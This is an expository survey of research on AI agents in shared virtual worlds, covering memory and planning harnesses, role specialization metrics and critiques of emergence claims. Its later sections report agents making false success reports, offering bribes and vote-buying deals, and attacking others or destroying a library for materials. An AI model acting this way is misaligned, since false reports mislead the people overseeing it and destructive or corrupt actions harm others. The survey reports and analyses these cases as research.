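# Cooperation, roles and conflict among AI agents and humans in shared virtual worlds

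## Virtual worlds, their inhabitants and the basic concepts

A shared virtual world is a computer-simulated environment in which several inhabitants act together. Online games made such worlds familiar, with people as the main inhabitants. Researchers and companies now populate them with AI agents, which are programs that observe a world, choose actions in it and are affected by the results. Some of these populations last for hours and others for months. Their members divide up work, share or exhaust resources, make and break rules, and fight. Researchers study how such patterns arise and what changes when people inhabit the same world. Some also think these groups could lead to safer AI. The company Softmax, for example, proposes "organic alignment", in which agents come to share the goal of their group's flourishing because they depend on one another. Most of the evidence comes from worlds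 with no human inhabitants, and the findings may not hold for agents among people.

### What makes a world shared

Richard Bartle helped create MUD, an early multiplayer text game. In *What Are Virtual Worlds?*, Bartle (2003) calls a world shared when several people can affect the same environment at the same time, and persistent when it keeps existing and developing while nobody is interacting with it. Persistence makes one inhabitant's actions matter to those who come later, who may, for example, find a chest already emptied.

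No definition of a virtual world is generally accepted. Nevelsteen (2015), in *Virtual World, Defined from a Technological Perspective*, tested properties against 26 technologies and reached a strict definition that excludes worlds where each agent must wait for the others to finish a turn. Under the full wording in *“Virtual World” Definition*, the number of humans can be zero, so a world inhabited only by programs still qualifies. Excluding turn-based worlds would leave out much of the research, because many experimental worlds advance in steps. A looser definition suits the subject better, in which a world keeps its state and has several inhabitants whose actions affect one another.

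The simplest example of a virtual world is a grid world, a board of square cells on which each agent makes one move or performs one act, such as picking an apple, per time step. It takes so little computation that an agent can play millions of rounds. Smallville, a richer world that a Stanford group built in 2023, is a simulated town on a flat tile map where 25 agents walk between locations, use objects and hold conversations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each step represents ten seconds of town time. Minecraft, a commercial game, has a three-dimensional landscape of blocks in which players dig, farm, craft tools, build and attack each other, and it sets no single goal.

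The length of a run also matters, since habits and grudges take time to form. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) reports runs of 48 hours for Smallville and two weeks for Emergence World, a set of five simulated towns. AI Village, where 15 agents work on their own computers and talk in a group, had reached 435 days of four-hour sessions.

### Agents that learn from reward and agents that run on language models

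In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from reward, usually starting with no knowledge of its world. Its policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, is typically a neural network with random initial settings. The designer writes a reward function that returns a number after each step, say +1 for an apple and −1 for an injury. A training algorithm adjusts the network so actions leading to high reward become more probable. Formally, it searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a group, the designer must also decide whether to score each agent separately or give all members a common score, called a team reward. Training often pairs an agent only with copies of itself (self-play), which doesn't show how it will act with an unfamiliar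 partner.

A language-model agent uses a large language model, a network trained to continue text, to make its decisions. Van Duijn and colleagues describe such an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that writes the prompt, passes the model's answer to the world as an action, and stores what happened for later use. The model normally stays fixed during the run, and the agent changes because its stored record grows. Such an agent can bargain in plain English from the start, and researchers can read everything it writes. It also brings along whatever its training text contained about farmers, police officers, taxes and birthday parties. That text includes thousands of stories about guards, for example, whereas a reward-trained agent in a grid world has to discover guarding for itself.

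Some of this research uses much simpler programs. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small fraction of bots acting at random can improve coordination in a network of people. An agent therefore doesn't have to be sophisticated to have a strong effect on a human group.

### How people take part

A human player with equal powers holds the same kind of seat as an agent, with the same actions and the same stakes. This is the least studied arrangement. Han and colleagues write that behavioural research has largely overlooked societies in which humans and AI systems mix. That is an expert judgement and no count of studies, but the available experiments fit it, since they tend to be short tasks with no world around them:

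- In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), 240 people and 240 GPT agents filled 24 rooms of 20 drivers, who chose routes for 40 rounds. The people knew that some players were AI-controlled, though not how many or which; the agents received no word that humans were present.
- *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) compared networks of people, networks of agents running on the model Grok, and networks with half of each.
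- *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) gave each round of a word-guessing game at random to a person or to an agent running on Google's Gemini, without telling the people that AI might be involved.

Nobody in these experiments could build a house, rob a neighbour or return the next day to what the others had left behind.

An owner creates an agent, instructs it and lets it act, so what the agent does is partly the owner's doing. *AIvilization v0* (2026) describes a persistent world, opened to the public in late August 2025, where people made agents, steered them and talked with them. A visitor enters a world to talk with agents that already live there. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes a text world built for people to interact with the agents in real time, whereas earlier work had concentrated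 on agents socialising with each other.

Designers and observers stay outside the virtual world. They write the characters, set the rules and read the logs, and in an agent-only world they are the only humans involved. *Observable Social Life Spaces* (2026) studies the effect of watching by letting users observe agents going about their routines in a continuously running world. Its results suggest that seeing an agent's social life may affect how equal the user feels to the agent.

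The labels a study uses do not reliably show which of these arrangements it used. For example, *Virtual Community* (2025) presents "an open world for humans, robots, and society", but the humans in it are simulated avatars. "Mixed population" properly means a group containing both real people and AI agents, while a group of agents running on different AI models is a mixed-model population.

People can also take part unnoticed. Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, let any person with an API key (a password for programs) post on behalf of any registered agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined several of the most viral screenshots of supposed machine consciousness and found that they came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the platform.

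### Roles, cooperation and conflict

A role is a stable pattern of activity that distinguishes one member of a group from the others. An agent that mines today and bakes tomorrow has no role, and neither does one that mines all week in a village where everybody mines. A group has division of labour when its members hold different roles that together serve the group, as when one digs ore, another smelts it and a third stands watch.

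A designer can assign roles in the prompt or let the agents find their own. Van Duijn and colleagues treat this difference as one of degree, using AgentVerse as their example. Although AgentVerse recruits agents as experts and takes them through fixed stages of problem-solving, the agents also offered help without being instructed to and changed their behaviour when others criticised it.

Cooperation means acting to benefit other members of a group or the group as a whole, often to the actor's own disadvantage. Competition arises when agents pursue something they cannot all have. Conflict goes further, in that one agent acts to harm another, take what it holds or block it. Two Minecraft agents racing to the same iron deposit are competing; if one kills the other and takes its pickaxe, they are in conflict. These terms describe conduct without implying motives or feelings, which matters when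 the actor is a program.

### A social dilemma in numbers

Cooperation is hardest to explain in a social dilemma, where each member of a group gains by not contributing, yet all do better if all contribute. The standard example is the public goods game. Five players each hold one unit of money and either keep it or pay it into a common pot. The bank triples the pot and divides it equally among all five, including those who paid nothing.

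Each unit a player puts in the pot becomes three units, which are split equally among all five players. The contributor gets back 0.6 and so loses 0.4, whatever the others do, while each of the other four gains 0.6.

| Other players who pay | Your result if you pay | Your result if you keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

Keeping is better in every row. If all five players therefore keep, each ends with 1.0, although each would have had 3.0 if all had contributed. A single free rider among four contributors does best, with 3.4, and leaves the contributors with 2.4 each.

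When n players share a pot that is multiplied by m, a contributor gets back m/n of each unit contributed. Private and common interest therefore conflict when m lies between 1 and n. With five players and a multiplier of six, each unit contributed would return 1.2 units to the contributor, so a selfish player would contribute too.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the two-player version. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Repeating either game changes the players' incentives, because a player who sees a partner defect can withhold cooperation in the next round. Virtual worlds contain the same kind of dilemma without stated payoffs. For example, a night watch makes every villager safer,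 but each villager would rather sleep than serve on it.

### What "emergent" claims

A pattern is emergent if it arose from interaction and neither the designer nor the prompt assigned it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) define emergence similarly in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, as coordinated behaviour across a population that results from purely local interactions, without intervention by a central institution. Their example is the naming game, which they ran with language-model agents only. The program pairs two agents at random, and each picks a label, such as F or J. Each agent gains 100 points if the labels match and loses 50 if they differ. The agents then meet other partners, without seeing what the population as a whole is choosing. In time the population settles on one label.

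Anyone making a claim of this kind has to rule out three other explanations: the model was prompted to produce the pattern, it is repeating patterns from its training text, or an observer is seeing a pattern in noise.

Prompts can prescribe much of agents' behavior without appearing to. The agents of Smallville became known for a Valentine's Day party to which they invited each other, but van Duijn and colleagues point out that a user's prompt supplied the plan for it. The spread of the invitations may still count as emergent, though the wish to hold a party does not.

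A prompt can affect a behaviour without mentioning it. Ye and colleagues gave agents in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma the same persona, a strategic player out to maximise its payoff, and varied only the layout between prose, a bullet list and a table. Over 30 runs per condition, the change in layout shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but another model's by one point. A cooperation rate from a single prompt and a single model is therefore very weak evidence about agents in general. In reward-trained agents, the reward function may produce the behaviour. If healing a teammate earns points, healers appear because the designer rewarded healing.

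The possibility that agents are repeating their training text is harder to rule out. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised this objection to the naming game in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They described the set-up to 14 language models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled any known theory. Most identified a coordination game and gave the best move after a success, which is to repeat the same choice, but fewer predicted how the whole population would converge. They argued that agents that converge may only be reproducing published findings. They also objected that the simulation's code makes an agent drop every label except the last one that matched, which by itself favours further matches.

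Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that the code rule works pair by pair and cannot explain how pairs with different labels end up agreeing. When they asked the models who was playing, every answer named a single opponent rather than a population. An agent that rigidly kept its first successful label would hinder agreement across the group. Most tellingly, a small committed minority could overturn a settled convention, and populations running on one Llama model sometimes abandoned their convention without such a minority.

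The reply is convincing for the naming game, where the training text gives no reason to expect F or J to win. It is much less convincing for richer worlds. Text about villages is full of farmers, miners and guards, so Van Duijn and colleagues raise the same doubt about Project Sid, in which up to 1,000 agents in Minecraft took up those jobs.

*Machine Spirits* (2026) made a partial check by searching the reasons that agents gave for their price forecasts in an asset market for words that would show they recognized the experiment. The model o3 used "laboratory" 311 times in 1,800 justifications, but to argue for ways to earn more, not to imitate human subjects. Finding no such words would prove little, because a model can draw on a text without naming it. Agents that learn only from reward, in a world without text, do not have this problem.

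Researchers are most likely to mistake noise for structure when they look for roles. Suppose ten agents choose among five activities at random. By the end of the day, each will have done one activity more often than the others, and an observer could label one agent a miner and another a cook. If the labels reflect real roles, those based on the first half of the log should predict behaviour in the second half.

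*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) applies a stricter version of this idea. It measures how well the states of individual agents predict a later state of the group, then repeats the calculation on shuffled copies of the data to estimate what chance alone would produce. The real groups scored higher than the shuffled copies, which rules out chance, but agents that follow a hint in the prompt or a familiar script would also pass this test.

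## How a language-model agent lives among others

The model stays fixed during a run, so anything an agent appears to know about its neighbours must be in the prompt that the harness writes for its next decision. The design of the harness therefore limits the social life an agent can have. The historical starting point is Smallville, from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). Its agents ran on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Each began with a one-paragraph biography, which the program split into the agent's first memories.

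### One cycle of perceiving, deciding and storing

On the afternoon of 13 February, an agent named John Lin, a pharmacist, comes home early while his son Eddy, also an agent, is walking in the garden. The town's server adds short sentences to John's record describing what is within his visual range, including Eddy's walk. The harness then searches the record for John's relationship with Eddy and for what Eddy is doing. The model condenses the results into a summary that Eddy is John's son, is composing a piece for his class, and likes to walk while he thinks about music.

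The program then gives the model this summary, the time, John's situation and the new observation, and prompts it to decide whether John should react. The model generates a suggestion that John ask Eddy about the music. The program rewrites John's plan from that minute on and prompts the model for his opening line. That line counts as an event for Eddy, so the program runs the same search and summary for him before he answers. The two take turns speaking until one ends the conversation, and the program can retrieve what they said when they next meet. Smallville rebuilds John's view of Eddy at each meeting from the memories the search finds, instead of storing that view as a fixed entry.

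### How the program picks memories

An agent soon has more memories than fit in a prompt, so Park and colleagues rank them with a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × recency + w₂ × importance + w₃ × relevance

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for each game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the memory forms. Cleaning a room gets a 2 and asking a crush out on a date gets an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The model turns both texts into vectors (lists of numbers), and the program takes the cosine of the angle between them. The program then rescales each of the three scores so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. All three weights are 1 in Smallville.

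Suppose someone asks Tom, who works at the pharmacy, whether there will be a Valentine's Day party. His memories include receiving an invitation 30 hours ago and unpacking boxes an hour ago. The numbers here are invented. Across all his memories, recency ranges from 0.786 (for a memory untouched for 48 hours) to 1, importance from 1 to 9, and the cosine from 0.10 to 0.90.

| | Invitation: raw value | Invitation: rescaled | Boxes: raw value | Boxes: rescaled |
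|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency | 0.860 | 0.347 | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| Importance | 6 | 0.625 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Relevance | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.30 | 0.250 |
| Score | | 1.847 | | 1.352 |

The invitation scores higher although it is much older. If the question were what Tom had been doing that day, and the two relevance values were swapped, the boxes would score higher, by 1.977 to 1.222.

The unscaled recency score takes almost six days to fall by half, so over a two-day run it would barely distinguish one memory from another. Rescaling gives recency more effect on the ranking. Each retrieval also resets a memory's recency, which favours memories that the agent already uses often. The harness adds memories to the prompt in ranked order until the prompt is full. Memories that don't fit stay in storage but have no influence on what the agent does next.

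### Reflection and planning

Raw observations are a poor basis for judging other people. When a user asked the student Klaus whom he would choose to spend an hour with, he named Wolfgang, a neighbour in his dormitory. Klaus had met Wolfgang more often than anyone else, but only in passing.

Park and colleagues therefore added reflection. When the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the harness shows the model the agent's latest 100 records and prompts it for three questions that can be answered from them. The harness then retrieves memories for each question and prompts the model to draw conclusions and cite the supporting records. It saves these conclusions as new memories, so later reflections can build on them. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

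Planning keeps an agent's behaviour consistent over a day. Without it, Klaus would have lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one o'clock, because lunch is a plausible action at each of those times taken alone. The harness prompts the model for a plan of the day in five to eight blocks, breaks these into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, and stores the result with the other memories. Agents also need plans to meet by arrangement, because each of them must reserve the time.

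To test the design, 100 people watched replays of agents' lives and ranked answers to interview questions by believability. The full design rated highest, at 29.89 on a scale similar to chess ratings. The rating fell to 26.88 without reflection and to 21.21 without any stored memories. Answers that crowdworkers wrote in the agents' voices rated 22.95, though Park and colleagues did not intend these to represent the best that people could do. All versions drew on the same two-day run of the full design, so the ratings measure how believably an agent talks about its life and don't show how the town would have developed without reflection.

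### How news spread through Smallville

Park and colleagues also studied the town's agents as a community over two game days without human intervention. They had planted two pieces of news, each known to only one agent at first: Sam's candidacy for mayor and Isabella's plan for the Valentine's Day party at her café. At the end, they asked all 25 agents about both and checked each "yes" by looking for a supporting conversation in the agent's record.

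By the end, eight agents knew of the candidacy and thirteen knew of the party, up from one each. The number of pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from about 50 to about 222, out of a possible 300.

Five of the twelve agents who had heard about Isabella's party attended. Three of the other seven said they had something else to do. The remaining four expressed interest when asked but had not included the party in their plans for the day. An agent can hear about a party in one conversation, but to attend, it must also retrieve the invitation at the right time and plan around it. These results come from a single run, with no human town for comparison.

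A human user could enter Smallville by taking over a resident or by arriving as a stranger. In either case the agents would notice the user, start conversations and remember them, as they did with each other. A user could also question an agent in a stated role, such as a reporter asking about the election, or speak as its "inner voice", which made the agent more likely to treat the words as an order. When a user, speaking as John's inner voice, told him that he would run against Sam, John entered the race and told his wife and son. Users could also change objects, for instance by setting Isabella's stove on fire. Park and colleagues present these as demonstrations of what users could do in the town, and did not measure how human residents would have changed it.

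### One decision for both speech and action

Simulating two days in Smallville took several days of computing and cost thousands of dollars. That is too slow for agents that must answer human players. The company Altera wanted its Minecraft agents to respond to people and to each other in real time. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture Altera built for this, called PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration).

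A PIANO agent consists of ten modules that run at the same time, including memory, goal generation, social awareness, talking and skill execution. Each reads from and writes to a shared store called the agent state. The modules work at different speeds, so a small, fast neural network can handle a reflex, such as reacting to an attack, while a language model is still working on a long-term goal.

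Running modules in parallel can make an agent say one thing and do another. *Project Sid* gives an example with two agents, Abby and Bob. Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Her talking module answers "Sure thing!", because that is a natural reply to a polite request, while her action module, in a separate call to the model, chooses to go exploring. Neither module has access to the other's choice, and Bob may then try to mine even though he has no pickaxe. A single call could produce both words and actions, but this becomes unwieldy once the agent must also control its gaze, face and separate parts of its body.

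PIANO instead leaves high-level decisions to one module, the Cognitive Controller, which receives selected parts of the agent's state and broadcasts each decision to the other modules. If the decision is to explore, the talking module must base its answer to Bob on that decision. The designers choose what information reaches the controller, and can make an agent more sociable, for example, by always including social information.

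It is unclear how well the controller works, because the experiments never removed it. Even the stripped-down baseline agent kept it, along with memory and skill execution. There is better evidence for the social-awareness module, which summarises how others seem to feel about the agent. In a run of 50 agents lasting over four hours, Ahn and colleagues had a language model score each agent's likeability twice, once from its assigned traits and once from the other agents' summaries. The correlation between the two scores was 0.81 with the social modules and 0.62 without them. Differences in likeability also showed up more than twice as strongly in the summaries when the modules were on. These results show that traits written into prompts come through in other agents' impressions, but no human judged either the traits or the impressions. The module also affected whether agents settled into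 lasting occupations. All inhabitants in these experiments were agents.

### More recent designs

Emergence World, the set of five simulated towns, explicitly stores each agent's view of others (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). Each of the ten agents in a town has three memory systems. An episodic memory records events and dialogue automatically, but the agent must query it to retrieve anything. A diary holds summaries the agent writes for its own later use. The relationship memory contains a label for each acquaintance, chosen from 20 types such as collaborator or rival, along with a level of trust and a history.

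The harness lists these relationships in the prompt at every turn, grouped from close bonds to tensions. This makes an agent less likely to forget a feud than in Smallville, where the relevant memory appears in the prompt only if it ranks high enough. But a mistaken label also reappears at every turn until the agent changes it.

These agents can act only through tools, which are functions that the model calls by name. There are more than 120, including tools for walking, speaking, paying, voting, hugging and punching. About 30 are always available. Others become available when they are relevant to the agent's recent reasoning, or only when certain conditions are met. For example, an agent must be at the town hall to vote. The program enforces these conditions regardless of what the agent says. The prompt still influences social behaviour a good deal. It includes instructions to show strong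 feelings with physical actions and suggests hugging, kissing and flirting, so a hug is weak evidence of spontaneous affection. Humans designed and observed the towns but did not live in them.

Planning is harder in a busy economy because other agents keep changing the situation. By the time an agent reaches the market, the price its plan relied on may have changed. *AIvilization v0* addresses this by dividing a long-term goal into parallel branches, such as study, production, trade and social contact. The planner breaks each branch into smaller tasks and picks the one that best fits current conditions. Before the agent acts, a simulator tests the proposed steps against the world's rules. It repairs small faults locally and triggers a new plan only if that fails.

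In a controlled test with 80 agents per version, the division into branches and objectives raised the gain in education by 14.51 points on tasks with several goals. Each agent also has a self-portrait, a text about its identity. The user supplies a role and personality type as the starting point, and the text changes with the agent's experience. Owners' instructions pass through the same memory, and in the public run, self-portraits changed more over short periods when owners steered their agents more.

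An agent can also write its own control programs. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), four agents played the game by writing short JavaScript programs, for instance to walk somewhere and mine all the iron nearby. A program typically ran for about half a minute and returned text describing what had happened, which the agent used to write its next program. Messages from teammates arrived with that text, so an agent in the middle of a long task could not respond to a call for help until its program ended.

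Each agent kept private notes and could read a memory shared by the team. When an agent's working text grew too long, the system compressed it, and agents were instructed to save anything they had to keep. Researchers watched the run and could stop it, but no human played.

### Lost memories, shared errors and empty promises

Our knowledge of failures in these systems comes from the teams that built them, who had full logs but also an interest in the outcome. In Smallville, the problem was usually that a memory search missed something. Rajiv had heard about Sam's candidacy but told an interviewer that he hadn't followed the election closely. Tom was unsure whether there was a Valentine's Day party, yet remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella there. The search had found his plan for the party but not the invitation.

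Agents also added details. Isabella claimed that Sam would make an announcement the next day, though he had never told her so. Yuriko said her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, a fact about the eighteenth-century economist that came from the model's training.

Other agents could also persuade an agent to act out of character. Isabella rarely refused suggestions for her party, even ones that did not suit her, such as a Shakespeare reading or a networking event, and she later said she was interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect the cause is instruction tuning, the training that makes chat models helpful and polite. If they are right, some of the harmony in such towns comes from this training.

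False beliefs do more damage in a group because one agent's output becomes part of another's prompt. An agent that falsely claims to be eating a bagel may stop looking for food, and a neighbour who hears the claim may plan as if it were true. *Project Sid* gives this kind of chain as one reason groups of agents stall, but does not count how often it happens.

In Emergence World's mixed-model town, where agents ran on models from four companies, the residents proposed creating a new member called Lux. The town hall's administrator, a background program that also runs on a language model, marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The surviving agents still spent several days preparing, adopted a welcome protocol and published a letter to the newcomer. Akkil and colleagues count Lux among their cases of misinformation, but the agents had reason to expect Lux from the town's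 own records. The researchers also describe the town running on Gemini as one of "shared hallucination", meaning its agents sustained elaborate stories with no basis in the state of the world. That label reflects their own reading of the logs against a coarse set of categories.

Talk without action is easier to count when it involves money, because a ledger records the payments. Agents in the town running on Grok made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and offered five bribes. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two vote deals, one that involved no money and one in which the recipient gave the money back. They found no completed bribe. In Emergence World, promising and paying are separate tool calls, and an agent that promises to pay is not required to do so. A controller like PIANO's could align what an agent says and does at one moment, but keeping a promise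 also requires remembering it later. A researcher who read only the conversations would infer far more corruption, or in other cases more cooperation, than took place.

Some false reports are plain errors. An agent called Genome announced that it had sent a credit two seconds after the transfer had failed for lack of funds. Akkil and colleagues class this as deception, but the agent may simply have ignored the error message. In the Minecraft team, one agent announced a success that had not happened because its code sent the message regardless of the result. The agent retracted it two minutes later. Another agent reported returning with twelve units of blaze powder, a material the team needed, one second after burning to death. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. Faldor and colleagues had instructed the agents to verify results and report them honestly, so these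 corrections may be due as much to the prompt as to working in a team.

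## How agents divide the work without assigned jobs

Copies of one agent with the same goal might all choose the same work. To divide the work, they need some small difference between them to start from, a way to see what the others are doing, a preference for work that nobody has taken on, and something that keeps each agent in its job once it has begun.

Suppose three agents running on the same model arrive in a village with a farm, a mine and no night watch. Language models usually sample from a range of probable answers, so identical prompts can lead to different first choices. One agent starts farming. If the harness adds each agent's choice to the others' prompts, the second agent has a reason to mine and the third has a reason to stand watch. Without that information, all three may well farm, since the same model tends to produce the same answer.

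Practice can then keep an agent in its job. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which an agent's output of a good equals the share of time spent on it multiplied by log(1 + skill). A full round of work on one good adds 1 to the agent's skill at producing it. If an agent starts with a skill of 2 in everything, one round of farming raises its farming skill to 3, and another round of farming will then yield 26% more than a round of mining. Reputation can have a similar effect. If neighbours take their ore to the agent that smelted it last time, that agent keeps getting smelting work.

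Researchers saw language-model agents fill gaps in each other's work as early as 2023. In *AgentVerse*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2023) had small groups of agents craft items in Minecraft and discuss who should do what before each round of action. In one example, an agent named Alice proposed to collect sugar cane for paper while another, Bob, waited, but Bob suggested that both collect it. In another, Alice and Bob finished their own tasks and offered to help a third agent, Charlie, who was still short of leather. Chen and colleagues call this volunteering. They use "conformity" for cases such as Charlie returning to the common task after the others criticised him for crafting unrelated items.

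They also report destructive acts, in which an agent attacked other agents or destroyed a village library to get materials faster. These are selected examples without rates, so they don't show how common any of the behaviours was. Conformity doesn't always help a group either. In the framework's maths tests, agents running on the older GPT-3.5 sometimes dropped a correct answer after another agent's wrong feedback, which caused roughly 10% of the errors.

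### Measuring specialization

The entropy of an agent's activities measures how widely it spreads its time:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of time the agent spends on activity k. An agent that only farms has an entropy of 0 bits. One that divides its time equally between farming and mining has 1 bit, and one that farms 90% of the time and mines 10% has 0.47 bits.

Entropy describes one agent at a time. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two agents, P and Q:

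JSD = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

The first term is the entropy of the agents' averaged activity profiles, and the second is the average of their separate entropies. The result runs from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles with nothing in common. If one agent farms 90% of the time and mines 10%, and the other does the reverse, their average profile is half farming and half mining. That average has an entropy of 1 bit and each agent's profile has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the divergence is 0.53 bits.

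| Farming and mining shares of the two agents | Average individual entropy | Entropy of the pair | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 and 0/100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90/10 and 10/90 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 90/10 and 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same subtraction works for larger groups if the first term is the entropy of the whole group's activity, but the maximum can then exceed 1.

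Short records inflate the divergence between agents. If two agents each choose between farming and mining by coin toss ten times, one might farm seven times and the other three. Their divergence would then be 0.12 bits, although neither has a role. Shuffling the recorded acts among the agents shows how much divergence chance alone would produce.

The divergence also doesn't detect coordination without fixed roles. Two agents that swap jobs every hour, with one always farming while the other mines, each end up with a 50/50 profile and a divergence of 0. Mutual information, which measures how much one agent's activity reveals about the other's at the same moment, would be 1 bit here, because anyone who knows what one agent is doing can tell what the other is doing. Riedl's test in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) is similar but measures how well the present predicts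 the future.

### Thirty identical villagers

*Project Sid* contains the best-known test of whether roles appear among agents that start out alike. Each run placed 30 agents, with no human players, in a Minecraft village for 20 minutes, about one day of game time. All the agents had the same two traits, a preference for working alone and a habit of telling others what they were doing. They knew the locations of farmland, a cave with ores, a pasture, a forest and the town hall. They shared the goal of surviving together and creating an efficient village. In the project's separate tax vote, agents instead started with distinct occupations.

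Every 5 to 10 seconds, the harness gave each agent's model a summary of what other agents were doing and prompted it for a subgoal. After the run, the language model GPT-4o inferred each agent's roles from its subgoals, taken in rolling sets of five. These roles included farmer, miner, engineer, guard, explorer and blacksmith. They differed between agents, and most agents kept the same role for most of the run.

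Altera repeated the experiment without the social-awareness module, which builds profiles of the other agents. Roles became more alike across the village and no longer lasted. Altera measured this with the entropy of the role labels across the whole population. Thirty agents spread evenly over six roles would give an entropy of 2.58 bits, and 30 farmers would give 0. Labels drawn at random would also score close to 2.58, so high entropy indicates specialization only when combined with the separate evidence that agents kept their roles.

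Two further versions changed only the wording of the common goal. In one, the goal was a military society with strong defences, and in the other it was an artistic village with thriving culture. Altera ran each version three times. Scouts and strategists appeared only in the military villages, and curators and collectors only in the artistic ones.

The prompt partly explains the result. The words "military" and "artistic" suggest strategists and curators, and agents were instructed to keep their current subgoal unless they had accomplished it. But the prompt did not specify which agent should farm and which should mine. Rolling sets also make the labels look stable, because each set shares four of its five subgoals with the previous one. Neither the prompt nor this overlap easily explains why Altera found no lasting roles in the villages without social awareness, where it labelled subgoals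 the same way. Although there were only three runs per version, this contrast is the experiment's best evidence that agents adjusted to one another.

The role labels are less reliable. GPT-4o labelled one agent an engineer because its subgoals all concerned an automated or semi-automated farm, but Altera acknowledges that "farmer" would also have fitted. When two agents do similar work under different labels, the village appears more specialised than it is.

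Altera therefore also checked what the agents did. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, fishers crafted rods and boats, guards crafted fences, and artists picked flowers. Most actions were largely exclusive to one role. This is stronger evidence than the subgoals, since an agent can say it will farm and then do something else. But Altera rescaled the counts both within each role and across roles, so a rare action that only one role performed can look as important as a common one. The chart doesn't show how much of a farmer's time went into farming, which is the figure needed to calculate entropy or divergence.

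Another serious explanation for these familiar village jobs is that the agents learned them from training text. Altera accepts that agents built on models trained on human knowledge can't show how social innovations would arise from nothing. Removing the agents' social awareness doesn't rule this explanation out, because they may need to see each other's jobs to complete a list they learned in training.

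### What a lock-in score of 0.972 means

Ji and colleagues studied a more abstract economy, with 18 agents and no human participants. Twelve agents belonged to two clans of six, and the other six had no family. Over 30 rounds, the agents formed communities and discussed who should produce what. Each agent then decided how to divide its working time among three goods, A, B and C. The program pooled each community's output and distributed it according to members' tastes. An agent's benefit depended on the good it had least of, relative to its taste for that good.

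In the equal-skills condition, every agent started with a skill of 2 in each of the three goods. In the complementary condition, one clan started with skills of 4, 1 and 1, the other with 1, 4 and 1, and the agents without family with 1, 1 and 4. Ji and colleagues ran each condition five times on the model DeepSeek-V3. A "lock-in" score, with a maximum of 1, levelled off at 0.972 with equal skills and 0.985 with complementary ones. They interpret this as stable specialization that arose without central coordination.

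The score can't support that conclusion, because it compares each agent only with itself. Under one of the paper's two definitions, the score is the cosine between the way an agent divides its time and the agent's skills, which equals 1 when the two have the same proportions. Skills grow with the time spent on them, so an agent that keeps any fixed timetable will develop matching skills. An agent that starts with equal skills and spends all 30 rounds on good A ends with skills of 32, 2 and 2, and scores 0.996. One that always splits its time equally ends with 12, 12 and 12, and scores exactly 1. A village of identical generalists would therefore score higher than the reported 0.972.

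The other definition is the cosine between an agent's skills and its own tastes as a consumer. An agent that produced only for itself would get the most practice making the goods it consumed most, so it would score close to 1 even though self-sufficiency is almost the opposite of division of labour.

The rules also provide most of the mechanism for dividing the work. Agents receive different tastes at random, practice makes them more productive at what they already do, and pooling means they don't have to produce everything they need. In the complementary condition, they start as specialists. It is still unclear whether agents noticed gaps in their community's production and filled them. Comparing the divergence between agents' timetables with shuffled data would be a much better way to find out.

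When Ji and colleagues removed the modules for emotion, moral judgement and social identity, lock-in barely changed. With DeepSeek-V3 it was 0.979, against 0.971 for the full version in the same comparison, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite it was 0.833 in both. The way the score works is a simpler explanation for this than their conclusion that stable specialization is largely native to language models. The lock-in figures for a third model, GPT-4o-mini, are identical to those for DeepSeek-V3, as are several other figures in the same comparison. This looks like a copying error, so the GPT-4o-mini figures shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

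The social modules did change whom agents tried to organise. With DeepSeek-V3, 44% of the proposals for dividing labour concerned other agents in the full version, against 14% in the reduced one. Proposals between the two clans fell from 6.9% of the total to 0.7%. These figures are more informative about coordination than the lock-in score, although the clans and their initial ties were also part of the set-up.

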